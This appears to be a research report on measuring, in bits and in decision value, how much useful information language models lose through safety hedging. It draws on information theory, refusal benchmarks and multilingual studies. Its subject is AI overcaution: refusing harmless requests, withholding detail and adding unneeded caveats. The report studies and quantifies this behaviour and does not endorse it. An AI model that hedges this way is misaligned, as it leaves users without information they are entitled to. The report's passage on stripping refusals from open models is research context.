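# Measuring how much useful information safety hedging removes: rate-distortion methods, refusal benchmarks and human ratings

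## Safety hedging, the alignment tax and the information theory needed to measure them

Developers train the language models behind chatbots to answer questions, but also to hold back where an answer could lead to harm. This caution affects ordinary answers too. A model may refuse, leave out detail, stay general where the user wanted specifics, or add warnings. This report calls all such changes safety hedging when caution is the reason for them. Hedging can keep dangerous material from people who would misuse it, but it can also take useful information away from people with harmless questions, and it is hard to say how much. Information theory, the mathematics of messages that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures such losses in bits. No published study appears to have measured safety hedging this way, so this report's figures in bits for hedged answers are illustrative calculations.

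If someone asks a chatbot how long to wait between doses of paracetamol, a full answer is that an adult should leave at least four hours and take no more than four doses in 24 hours. A more cautious model might advise spacing the doses out and following the packet. Another might give the full answer and add that it is not a doctor, that circumstances vary and that a pharmacist can advise. Another might decline to discuss medication at all.

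The refusal withholds everything the question asked for, and the general advice withholds a good part of it. The caveats leave the facts in place, but they take time to read and may make the reader less confident that four hours is really the figure. It is easy to agree on that ordering but harder to agree on how large each loss is. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has a judge model score replies to harmless prompts from 0 to 10. A direct answer scores 0, one with a brief disclaimer 2, and an answer to an easier or safer version of the question 4. An apologetic refusal scores 9, or 10 if it also talks down to the user. Training then rewards each reply with 1 minus a tenth of its score, so the vague paracetamol answer would keep 0.6 of the reward. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sorts replies into compliance and refusal only, and counts a reply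 that looks helpful but holds back the core information as a refusal. The same vague answer therefore loses 40% under the first rule and 100% under the second. Both figures depend on how someone chose to score the replies, not on a measurement of what the reader learned.

The full answer, X, is the answer without the changes made for caution, and the cautious answer, Z, is the answer with them. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, so only the last of the four replies is an over-refusal. A safe completion gives as much help as a safety policy allows instead of refusing outright, and some developers now train models directly to do this. As models move from refusals to safe completions, more of the loss should be missing content, which can't be measured by counting refusals.

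*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) already provides evidence of such a loss. It compared safety-trained models with copies of the same models that had the safety behaviour removed. Both answered harmless questions that sound sensitive, and a judge model picked the more helpful reply. On two of the three question sets, the safety-trained models were judged substantially less helpful even though differences in refusal were close to zero in most settings. Where both copies had answered, the judge's preferences depended mostly on how actionable and complete the replies were. This last finding is tentative because it relies on labels from another language model, but it suggests that safety-trained models leave out information without saying so.

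### The alignment tax

Safety hedging is one part of the alignment tax, which is the usefulness or capability lost by making a model safer. The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the spread of the phrase to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry recommends a 2017 page by Yudkowsky on the extra development time that aligning an advanced AI would take, and cites a 2020 talk by Christiano on ways of dealing with the tax. In this early usage, the tax falls on the developer. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry counts extra developer time and computing power as well as reduced performance. The tax can range from zero, where alignment doesn't reduce performance and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a maximum where aligning a system destroys all of its performance.

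Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. To make models helpful, honest and harmless, they used a prompt of about 4,600 words containing fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. They then ran capability tests with and without the prompt. On two tests of Python programming, the small models did worse with the prompt, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did somewhat better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt is a very mild intervention, and none of the fourteen conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request. The results are therefore only weak evidence of how training a model to be cautious affects its capabilities.

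In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used "alignment tax" to describe a drop in performance after they trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on human preferences. The model's scores fell on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing in updates on the original training text removed much of the drop. They also listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the new model's remaining mistakes, but did not count those answers as part of the tax.

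The term "tax" has since been applied to more quantities, so any reported figure needs to state what it measures. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes both the general capability lost to a safety technique and the difficulty of implementing it. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge, defines the "safety tax" as the gap in refusal rates between the most sensitive questions and less sensitive ones. The instruction-trained version of OLMo-32B, an open model, had a tax of 0.253, or about 25 percentage points. Yet across the models tested, alignment had not reduced accuracy on the sensitive questions they did answer, so a tax measured only by the accuracy of those answers would have shown no loss. Yoon and colleagues call their own quantity Safety Cost, partly because earlier work had used "safety tax" narrowly for lost reasoning ability.

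### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Information theory uses averages over many messages, so a single question about paracetamol is not enough. Suppose instead that users ask about many medicines, and that the correct minimum gap between doses is 4, 6, 8 or 12 hours, each in a quarter of cases. The useful variable, U, is what a legitimate user is trying to find out, which here is that gap.

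Entropy measures how uncertain the user is before reading anything. The formula is

H(U) = −Σ p(u) log₂ p(u),

where the sum runs over the possible values and p(u) is the probability of each. Four equally likely values give 2 bits, which matches the two yes-or-no questions one would need to pin down the gap. If the 4-hour medicines made up half of all questions, the 6-hour ones a quarter and the other two an eighth each, the entropy would drop to 1.75 bits, because the user could guess better to begin with.

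Mutual information measures how much of this uncertainty an answer removes:

I(U;Z) = H(U) − H(U|Z),

where H(U|Z) is the average uncertainty left after reading Z. A full answer names the gap and conveys all 2 bits. Say the general advice only separates medicines that people take "several times a day" (4 or 6 hours) from those they take "two or three times a day" (8 or 12). One yes-or-no question is still open, so the advice conveys 1 bit. The full answer with caveats conveys 2 bits. A refusal in the same words whatever the medicine conveys none.

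A model that always gives the general advice and one that gives a full answer half the time, at random, and otherwise refuses both convey 1 bit on average and lose 1 bit. A refusal count would miss this equal loss, giving 0% for the first model and 50% for the second. But the average in bits doesn't show that the second model gives half its users all the information and the other half none.

The figure of 2 bits for the answer with caveats also assumes an ideal reader, who finds "four hours" however much text surrounds it. A hurried reader may miss it. Usable information is what a reader of limited ability can extract, and it can be lower than the mutual information.

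A related quantity, KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler), measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(u) log₂ [p(u)/q(u)].

Before reading, the user gives each of the four gaps a probability of one quarter. After reading the advice "several times a day", the user gives the 4-hour and 6-hour gaps a probability of one half each and the others zero. The divergence of the new belief from the old one is log₂ (0.5/0.25), or 1 bit. The average of this divergence over all the answers a user might receive equals the mutual information.

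The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it is not symmetric. It is 0.50 bits from the belief "89% yes, 11% no" to an even split, but 0.68 bits in the other direction. In the dosing example, swapping the old and new beliefs makes the divergence infinite, because some gaps that were possible under the old belief have zero probability under the new one. A user who has excluded the true value is therefore infinitely wrong by this measure, which is a sensible warning about confident wrong answers.

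One more result limits what rewriting an answer can do. Suppose the cautious answer depends on the useful variable only through the full answer: someone takes X and edits it into Z without consulting anything else. The data processing inequality then states that

I(U;Z) ≤ I(U;X).

*To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, applies the same inequality to compressed representations. Suppose U is a yes-or-no fact with even odds, and X states it correctly 89% of the time. X conveys roughly 0.50 bits about U. If an editor copies X into Z and flips 11% of the entries, Z is right about 80% of the time and conveys 0.29 bits. Editing Z further cannot recover the difference.

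The inequality applies only when Z draws on nothing beyond X. A model that adds "check that your cold remedy does not also contain paracetamol" may be supplying a fact that the full answer lacked. Z then draws on more than X, so the theorem does not rule out a hedge that increases the total information.

### The rate-distortion function

Mutual information measures how much information reached the receiver. Rate-distortion theory gives the minimum that must reach the receiver when some errors are acceptable. Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, traces the theory to Shannon's 1948 paper and his 1959 coding theorem.

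The theory needs a distortion measure, a rule that says how bad it is to receive one thing in place of another. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, a chapter of their standard textbook, write it as a function d(x, x̂), the cost of representing the symbol x by the symbol x̂. The simplest choice is Hamming distortion, which charges 0 for a correct symbol and 1 for a wrong one, so that the average distortion is just the error rate. The rate-distortion function is then

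R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all ways of producing X̂ from X with average distortion at most D.

R(D) is defined as a minimum because each bit of information that the reproduction X̂ carries about X has to be sent, and the distortion limit already guarantees the quality. Shannon proved that codes can meet this limit at any rate above R(D) if they encode long enough blocks of symbols at once, and that no code can meet it at a rate below R(D).

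For a fair coin the answer is short. Let h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1−D) log₂ (1−D), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. Then

R(D) = 1 − h(D), for D between 0 and ½.

Cover and Thomas prove this in two steps. Each flip starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Once the receiver has the reproduction, the only uncertainty left is whether it is wrong. Since it is wrong at most a fraction D of the time, that uncertainty is at most h(D) bits, so the reproduction must carry at least 1 − h(D) bits. To show that this lower bound is attainable, they work backwards from a reproduction that is itself a fair flip, letting the original differ from it with probability D. The original is then also a fair flip, the error rate is D, and the mutual information is exactly 1 − h(D) bits.

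| Share of flips the receiver may get wrong | Bits needed per flip |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.71 |
| 11% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.00 |

Tolerating 11% errors halves the rate, to half a bit per coin flip. A receiver with no message gets 50% of the flips wrong, so half the information can achieve more than three quarters of the possible reduction in errors. A cautious answer that loses half the bits is therefore not necessarily half as useful, and working out how much usefulness it loses requires a distortion measure.

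To send half a bit per flip in the obvious way, Krishnamachari takes flips in pairs, sends only the first, and has the receiver assume that the second matched. The second flip is wrong half the time, so the overall error rate is 25%, compared with the theoretical minimum of 11%. Krishnamachari also shows that no code for pairs, at one bit per pair, can do better. Long blocks reduce the error rate because the sender can pick the closest match from an enormous list of prepared sequences, spreading small errors over the whole block.

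A model that omits facts does something similar to dropping every second item, and its answer to one person's question is a short message. R(D) is therefore best read as a lower bound for such answers. Part of the gap between a real answer and that bound comes from the message being short, and would exist even without any caution.

### The information bottleneck

The coin example depends on the choice of Hamming distortion, and there is no comparably obvious choice for text. Cover and Thomas note that shifting a speech recording by a tiny interval produces a large squared error, though a listener hears no difference. Comparing text word by word can be similarly misleading. "Leave at least four hours" and "wait four hours or more" share few words but mean the same thing, while changing "four" to "two" alters only one word but makes the advice wrong.

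In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) argue that choosing a distortion measure already means choosing which features of the signal matter, and that standard rate-distortion theory gives no guidance on that choice. Their solution is to specify a second variable that the compressed signal should help predict. For speech, this variable could be the transcript, which has far lower entropy than the sound wave but keeps all the words. If the goal is to identify the speaker, different information in the same recording becomes relevant.

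Write X for the original, T for the compressed version and Y for the relevant variable. The method looks for the way of producing T from X that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the number of bits T keeps about the original, which the method tries to reduce. The second is the number of bits T keeps about the relevant variable, which it tries to increase, and β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At β = 0 only compression counts, and the best T is the same for every X. As β grows without limit, the method keeps finer and finer detail.

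A small example shows the effect of the exchange rate β. Let each full answer contain the dosing gap (2 bits) and which of four equally common brand names the medicine sells under (another 2 bits, unrelated to the gap), and let Y be the gap. Keeping everything gives 4 − 2β, keeping only the gap gives 2 − 2β, keeping the vague version of the gap gives 1 − β, and keeping nothing gives 0. Keeping nothing gives the lowest value when β is below 1, and keeping exactly the gap does when β is above 1. Including the brand name as well always raises the value by 2. The threshold of 1 doesn't depend on the numbers in this example. By the data processing inequality, T cannot contain more bits about Y than about X, so when β is below 1 no choice of T can bring the value below 0.

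The solution also yields a distortion measure, so nobody has to choose one in advance. Tishby and colleagues show that the best T assigns each x to its compressed versions with probabilities that shrink exponentially with β times a KL divergence. This divergence measures how far what the compressed version implies about Y differs from what x implies about Y. Two answers are therefore close if they would leave the reader with similar beliefs about what they wanted to know. By this measure, the two wordings of the four-hour advice are identical, and "two hours" is far from both.

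With Z replacing T and U replacing Y, this suits measuring hedges much better than counting changed words does. It requires knowing the joint distribution of answers and relevant facts, which Tishby and colleagues take as given but which somebody has to estimate for real chatbot answers.

A deeper misfit is that both theories penalize I(X;T), the number of bits that pass from the original to the copy, regardless of what those bits are about. This suits a telephone line or a hard disk, where capacity is limited. Tishby and colleagues note that Shannon deliberately set aside the value of a message to its recipient. The bottleneck brings that value back, but only in the term that measures benefit.

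A safety policy restricts particular content, not the length of a response. A model may write two thousand words on the history of paracetamol, and an apologetic refusal is often longer than the answer it replaces. The restricted content is the hazardous variable, S, which in this example might be the amount that causes lasting harm. S could be a single number worth a few bits, and the policy would restrict it in a message of any length. The policy therefore has to limit the leakage, I(S;Z), and leave I(X;Z) unconstrained. The useful and hazardous variables can also overlap. A careful user needs the daily maximum printed on the packet, but that figure also gives some information about S.

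## Isolating the effect of caution: which two answers to compare

The information lost to hedging is I(U;X) − I(U;Z), the bits that the full answer X gives about the useful variable U minus the bits that the cautious answer Z gives. Someone using a cautious chatbot sees only Z, so anyone measuring the loss has to produce X some other way, and the result depends on the method. They can rewrite a full answer cautiously, add an instruction to be cautious to the model's prompt, train two models that differ only in their safety data, or compare a released model with a copy that no longer refuses.

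### Rewriting a full answer

Rewriting is the only one of these methods that can guarantee a loss of zero or more. Suppose a reader sees both answers. The total information doesn't depend on which one they read first, so

I(U;Z) + I(U;X|Z) = I(U;X) + I(U;Z|X).

Here I(U;X|Z) is the number of bits that X adds for someone who has already read Z, and I(U;Z|X) is the number that Z adds for someone who has already read X. Rearranging gives the loss:

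I(U;X) − I(U;Z) = I(U;X|Z) − I(U;Z|X).

If an editor makes Z from X alone, Z adds nothing for someone who has read X. I(U;Z|X) is then zero, and the loss equals I(U;X|Z), which cannot be negative. This is the data processing inequality again, with a formula for the size of the loss.

The guarantee fails once the editor draws on anything beyond X, such as the earlier warning about cold remedies. Suppose the user also wants to know whether common cold remedies contain the same medicine, a separate yes-or-no fact with even odds. The full answer gives only the dosing gap, worth 2 bits. The editor replaces the gap with the vaguer "several times a day", worth 1 bit, and adds a correct note about cold remedies, also worth 1 bit. The loss is zero, although the reader now knows less about timing and more about cold remedies.

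A language model working as the editor can easily add information that is not in X, because it has its own knowledge of medicines. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an example from outside safety, in which a second model rewrote AI agents' replies while also seeing the record of their work. The share of failed replies fell from 52% to 36%. The second model could replace a vague reference with the content it referred to. Such additions improve a reply, but they would spoil a measurement of what caution removes. An editor that may only delete or generalise, with a check that every claim in Z has a basis in X, comes closer to meeting the theorem's condition.

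Rewriting can also damage an answer in ways unrelated to caution. *Logical AI OS* (2026) tested a system that repairs answers which break their instructions. Blind labellers judged 57 of 60 original answers usable, compared with 36 after the system rewrote whole answers and 45 after it patched only the faulty parts. If a cautious rewrite did similar harm, comparing it directly with X would count all of that harm as an effect of caution. One control is to have the same editor rewrite X without any instruction to be careful, then compare the two rewrites. This gives up the guarantee of a non-negative loss, because the editor makes neither rewrite from the other, but it is probably worth doing when the editor is a language model.

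Scoring content separately from safety also helps, because a single overall score could hide the fact that a model makes answers safe by deleting most of their content. *PolicyMem* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite unsafe answers, rates each rewrite from 1 to 4 on safety, on how much information it preserves and on helpfulness.

Even a well-controlled rewrite measures only how one editor changes one text. Most chatbots don't write a full answer and then trim it, so the information lost in editing may differ from what a model leaves out when it is cautious from the start.

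### Adding an instruction to be cautious

The other methods generate X and Z separately, so the loss can be negative. For a yes-or-no fact with even odds, a model that gets it right 80% of the time conveys 0.28 bits. If a cautious version checks itself more carefully and gets it right 89% of the time, it conveys 0.50 bits. The loss is then −0.22 bits, which means caution increased the information conveyed.

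A negative figure can also come from chance, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, asked five open models to translate and summarise disturbing passages from Swiss criminal rulings, and made each request three times. The model refused or added a disclaimer all three times for 6.0% of the combinations of model and request, and once or twice for 12.9%. Differences between repeats of the same request made up 27% of all the variation. A comparison therefore needs several answers from each version.

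Adding an instruction has the advantage of keeping the model itself fixed, and it is easy to try on closed models. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) ran 13 models on fixed sets of requests and varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. They wrote 72 prompts, including some that told the model to prioritize refusing unsafe requests and others that told it to prioritize answering.

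More refusals could mean that a model has become better at spotting unsafe requests, or just that it refuses more readily. Gupta and Tanwisuth separate the two with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z the function that converts a proportion into units of the standard normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

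A higher d′ means that refusals track danger more closely. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily whatever it is asked.

The prompts mostly changed c, which averaged 0.553 under the answer-first prompts and 0.302 under the refuse-first ones, and was lower under the refuse-first prompts in all 13 models. The effects on d′ were smaller and varied between models. For a model with a d′ of 2.37, about the average, that shift in c would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. Making the instructions more explicit also lowered c, with no reliable change in d′. A loss measured after telling a model to be cautious therefore applies only to the wording tested. The three closed models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result is firmer for the ten open ones.

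The same wording can also increase refusals more in some models than in others. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) added the same safety prompt to several models and gave them harmless but sensitive questions. Refusals rose from 4.7% to 11.7% for GPT-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2.

The bigger problem is that a released model has already had safety training, so even its answer without the extra instruction is not a full answer. The comparison measures only the loss that the instruction adds. If training has already removed a detail, both answers lack it and the measured loss for that detail is zero.

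Prompting a model to drop its caution is unreliable. When Wuhrmann and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.3, a single sentence telling the model that it was an assistant at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court halved its refusals. But a much longer prompt that explicitly permitted disturbing content mainly reduced disclaimers and had only a moderate effect on refusals.

### Training matched models

In principle, the cleanest comparison is between two models with the same starting point and training, except that one also trains on safety data. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training chat models, includes this comparison. Removing the safety data lowered the safety scores and left most skills roughly unchanged. This suggests that safety data does little harm to general ability, but tests of general skills rarely include questions that would make a model cautious, so they could easily miss hedging.

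In practice the two models usually differ in more than caution. One possible source of full answers is OpenAI's "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), its developers filtered safety-related questions and refusals out of the training data and then rewarded the model for answering every query. Some of the difference between it and the released model could therefore come from that reward, rather than from the lack of safety training.

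The comparison model also matters. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compared a model trained to refuse with one trained to give safe completions, so its results show the difference between two kinds of caution, not how much usefulness is lost to caution.

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive stages of training, and comparing these is a cheaper substitute. *The Alignment Veto* followed OLMo-32B through three stages. The model's refusal rate on sensitive survey questions rose from 9.3% to 18.6% and then 35.7%. The accuracy of the answers it gave went from 0.599 to 0.670 and then 0.667, where 1 is perfect agreement with survey averages. The model seems to have kept knowledge that it stopped expressing. However, each stage also taught it other things, and the accuracy scores covered fewer questions as refusals rose.

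The same study also looked for the full answer inside the refusing model by reading off the probabilities that the model gave to each permitted survey answer at the moment of refusal. On sensitive questions, these hidden answers scored 0.718, against 0.690 for the answers that models gave openly. This method has the advantage of needing no second model, but it works only where the possible answers form a short list. Relabelling the options also changes the result for individual questions, so only averages over many questions mean much.

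### Removing refusals from a released model

Developers rarely publish a version of a model without safety training, but researchers can modify an open model so that it stops refusing, and treat the modified copy's replies as the full answers. They can then compare the model people use with one close to it, which costs far less than retraining.

The modified copy may still hedge. When Wuhrmann and colleagues removed refusals from Llama 3.3, its refusals on the court passages fell from 6.8% to zero, but disclaimers fell only from 7.9% to 5.1%. A loss measured against that copy would miss most of the information that disclaimers remove. Removing refusals also lowered the copy's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 7.1 points, while its scores on three other ability tests changed by less than a point. If the copy gives more false answers, it is a worse stand-in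 for X, and the comparison will underestimate how much information caution removes.

#### Safety Cost

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon and colleagues used this comparison for their main results. They define the Safety Cost for a language as the probability that a judge finds the modified copy's answer more helpful than the released model's. They tested Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B on harmless questions that sound sensitive, taking 100 each from XSTest, OR-Bench and the hardest part of OR-Bench. They asked each question in English and in translations into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, which made 1,800 prompts and 7,200 pairs of answers. The judge, GPT-5-mini, saw each pair in both orders and was told not to reward refusals or moralising.

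The meaning of a percentage depends on how the study counts ties. Yoon and colleagues took their scoring from an earlier benchmark, and *Chatbot Arena* (2024) sets out the rule: 10 points for a win, 5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, with a significant win or loss counted three times. Two equally good models would therefore score 50%, so a Safety Cost of 50, not 0, means no net loss.

| Model | Safety Cost in English | Length of the copy's answers relative to the released model's, in English | Average cost in other languages minus English | Same difference, answers of similar length only |
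|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5 | 0.71 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4 | 0.81 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1 | 0.96 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4 | 1.26 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Most of these scores count against the simplest reading of the study, that safety training made the answers less helpful overall. In English, the judge clearly preferred the released Gemma and Qwen2.5 to their modified copies, was evenly split on Llama, and preferred the copy only for Qwen3. For Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Llama together, only 11 of the 54 combinations of language and question set score above 50.

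It doesn't show that caution leaves answers just as useful either, because the modification may have made the copies worse. On ordinary multilingual tasks, Gemma's and Qwen3's copies scored almost 4 points below the originals, and the other two less than 1 point below. The differences in English scores track answer length more closely. The longer a copy's answers were relative to the original's, the better it did. Four models are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the judge was partly rewarding longer answers.

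The study's comparisons between languages are more reliable, because subtracting the English score cancels any damage the modification does equally in every language. Yoon and colleagues found that the damage on ordinary tasks was similar across languages. They also repeated the comparison with everyday instructions that shouldn't trigger caution, and Gemma's gap between other languages and English fell from 19.3 points to 6.2, while Qwen2.5's fell from 10.9 to about zero. This is decent evidence that, for two of the four models, speakers of other languages lose more to safety training than English speakers do, but it doesn't show how much either group loses.

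Refusals explain only part of these differences. They explain much of the difference on the hardest OR-Bench questions, where Gemma's loss was 30 points larger in Vietnamese than in English and its increase in refusals was 31 points larger. The match is much weaker on XSTest and ordinary OR-Bench questions. On ordinary OR-Bench questions, Gemma's loss was 25.5 points larger in Korean than in English, but refusals differed by only 5 points, so a refusal count would have missed most of the gap.

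The earlier finding about actionable and complete replies, which the study groups as informativeness, comes from labels that GPT-4.1 gave to the judge's reasons. Yoon and colleagues conclude from it that safety training suppresses detail, but the labels describe why the winning reply won, whichever model wrote it. Since the released models won more often than not, many of the labels probably describe details that the modified copy lacked. The judge also had instructions to look for missing information. In one of the study's examples, the two models explain how to test security cameras. The copy lists 14 steps and the released model 10, and the judge slightly prefers the longer list. The extra steps include testing the camera's movement and keeping records, and it is hard to see why caution would have removed them.

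The judge seems fairly reliable. Yoon and colleagues had one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese assess about 100 pairs. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.63 and 0.66. When the speaker and the judge both picked a winner, they picked the same one 88% to 93% of the time. With only one speaker per language, we can't tell how much people would have agreed with each other.

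#### The matched 8B checkpoints

Yoon and colleagues also trained a matched pair of models, which avoids any damage from modifying a finished model. Both started from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B-Base and learned from the same 60,000 multilingual examples. One then got 20,000 more ordinary multilingual instruction examples, and the other got 20,000 English safety examples. The researchers left out Korean because the small models wrote it too badly to judge.

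The Safety Cost was 57.9 in English and averaged 41.6 across Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The English figure is the study's best evidence of a real loss, because it is above 50 and the comparison model was not trained on safety data. With 300 questions per language, the standard error is roughly 3 points, so the English result is unlikely to be due to chance.

The figure of 41.6 is stranger because it means the judge preferred the safety-trained checkpoint. Yoon and colleagues argue that Qwen3's safety behaviour often fails to activate outside English, and their modified Qwen3-32B shows the same broad pattern, with English highest. But if the safety training had simply had no effect in the other languages, the score should have been near 50. Something else in the safety-trained checkpoint's 20,000 examples may have improved its answers, which is plausible because the two sets differ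 in language, subject and source as well as in safety content. These differences could also have pushed the English score up or down.

A better control would use 20,000 harmless examples in English, written in the same style as the safety data. Yoon and colleagues had the resources to train only one model family, and they acknowledge that modifying the larger models may have affected more than safety. Their method also requires access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so it cannot measure how much useful information safety training removes from closed models' answers. Outside researchers can still change the prompt or rewrite the answers, but only the developer can supply a version without the safety training.

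## Deciding what counts as useful information, and when a hedge supplies it

How much information is lost by replacing a full answer X with a cautious answer Z depends on what the user wanted to know. In the dosing example, the general advice is "several times a day" for minimum gaps of 4 or 6 hours and "two or three times a day" for gaps of 8 or 12, so it conveys 1 of the 2 bits about the minimum gap.

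Now suppose the user took a tablet five hours ago and only wants to know whether enough time has passed. That is long enough only for the 4-hour medicines, so the user starts with 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The advice settles the question if it indicates a longer gap, and otherwise leaves an even chance that enough time has passed, so it conveys 0.31 bits on average. If the user took the tablet seven hours ago, the same advice answers the question completely.

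| What the user wants to know | Bits from the full answer | Bits from the general advice | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum gap | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Whether five hours is long enough | 0.81 | 0.31 | 62% |
| Whether seven hours is long enough | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

All three are reasonable choices of the useful variable, U, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one. An evaluator who chose U after reading the answers could report a loss of zero or of 62%, so the evaluator should choose it beforehand, ideally using evidence about what people who ask the question do afterwards. Counting everything in the full answer as useful doesn't avoid the problem, because a cautious answer that dropped only the brand name would then lose 2 bits, as much as one that dropped the dosing gap.

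### Logarithmic loss

The evaluator also needs a distortion measure. The error rate is the obvious one, but it treats a reader who was nearly sure of the right answer the same as one who guessed it. Logarithmic loss, or log loss, takes confidence into account. The reader gives each possible value u a probability q(u), and pays

d(u,q) = log₂ [1/q(u)]

when the truth turns out to be u. Someone who gave the truth a probability of 1 pays nothing, someone who gave it one half pays 1 bit, and someone who gave it a quarter pays 2 bits.

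With this measure, rate-distortion theory becomes the information bottleneck. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) derives this from remote source coding, a problem where the sender wants to tell the receiver about U but can see only X. The sender can't know the exact distortion when the receiver is left with beliefs q, but can average it over the possible values of U given X. That average depends only on X and q, so this is an ordinary rate-distortion problem with X as the source.

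The receiver then has to choose q after reading Z. The average cost is lowest when q is the true distribution of U given Z, and that lowest cost is H(U|Z), the uncertainty left after reading. The rate-distortion function becomes

R(D) = min I(X;Z), over all ways of producing Z from X with H(U|Z) at most D.

Since I(U;Z) = H(U) − H(U|Z), keeping the distortion H(U|Z) at or below D is the same as requiring Z to carry at least H(U) − D bits about U. This is the bottleneck problem with a fixed minimum on I(U;Z) in place of the trade-off parameter β. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) states the same equivalence. *The Information Bottleneck Revisited or How to Choose a Good Distortion Measure* (2007) expresses it using the KL divergence between beliefs, and shows that this divergence gives the method properties that no other would.

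The meaning of the loss carries over to hedging. The difference I(U;X) − I(U;Z) equals H(U|Z) − H(U|X), which is the extra log loss an ideal reader incurs when predicting U from the cautious answer Z instead of the full answer X. If an editor made Z from X alone, the difference is also the average KL divergence between the reader's beliefs about U after seeing each answer. Anyone who reports the information lost to caution in bits has therefore chosen log loss as the distortion measure, even if only implicitly.

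### Why equal bits can give unequal help

Suppose a car has one of four equally likely faults. One answer narrows them down to two, each equally likely. Another names a single fault and is right 81% of the time, with the remaining 19% split equally among the other three. Both answers convey about 1 bit. A driver who can afford one repair fixes the car half the time with the first answer and 81% of the time with the second. A driver who can afford two repairs always fixes it with the first answer, but only 87% of the time with the second, by repairing the named fault and one other. Which answer is more useful therefore depends on how many repairs the driver can afford.

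The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) distinguishes three ways to compare sources of information. They can be compared by their value for one decision, by whether one beats the other in every decision, or by how hard the information is to produce or process. The second comparison goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) restates his theorem that source A is at least as good as source B for every decision exactly when someone could produce B from A by adding noise or deleting detail.

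A cautious rewrite made from X alone passes this test, so whatever the decision, a reader who makes the best use of the rewrite can never do better than one who makes the best use of the full answer. But when two models write X and Z separately, the theorem usually doesn't rank them, and the answer with more bits can lead to worse decisions.

Rauh and colleagues give an example with three possible situations, A, B and C, which have probabilities of 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. The user can take one action that pays 1 in B or another that pays 1 in C, and nothing pays in A. With a message that carries 0.31 bits about the situation, the user can earn at most 1/2 on average. With another that carries 0.66 bits, the most they can earn is 3/8. The second message is good at identifying A, where the user's choice makes no difference. A chatbot answer could similarly be precise about background but vague about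 the point on which the user has to act.

### Decision-value loss

The alternative to counting bits is to measure how much worse people's decisions become. Let u(a,U) be the payoff from action a when the truth is U. The value of an answer is the average payoff to someone who reads it and then chooses the best action:

V(Z) = E[max over a of E(u(a,U) | Z)],

where E stands for an average. The decision-value loss is V(X) − V(Z).

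Suppose that, for the user who took a tablet five hours ago, relief from a safe dose is worth 1, a dose taken too early is worth −3, and waiting is worth 0. With the full answer, the user takes a dose in the quarter of cases where the gap is four hours, which gives an average value of 0.25. With the general advice, a dose has at most a 50% chance of being safe, so taking one is worth at most −1 on average. The user therefore always waits and gets 0. The advice keeps 38% of the bits but none of the value, so it is no better than a refusal. If an early dose were worth −0.5 instead, the user would take a dose whenever the advice was "several times a day", and the advice would keep half the value.

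Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, give a simpler example of how the value of information can differ from its size in bits. A person acts only if some claim is more than 50% likely. News that moves them from 49% to 90% leads them to act and is worth 0.4 in the units of the example. News that moves them from 51% to 90% is worth 0, because they would have acted anyway. The two pieces of news are nearly the same size in bits, at 0.55 and 0.51.

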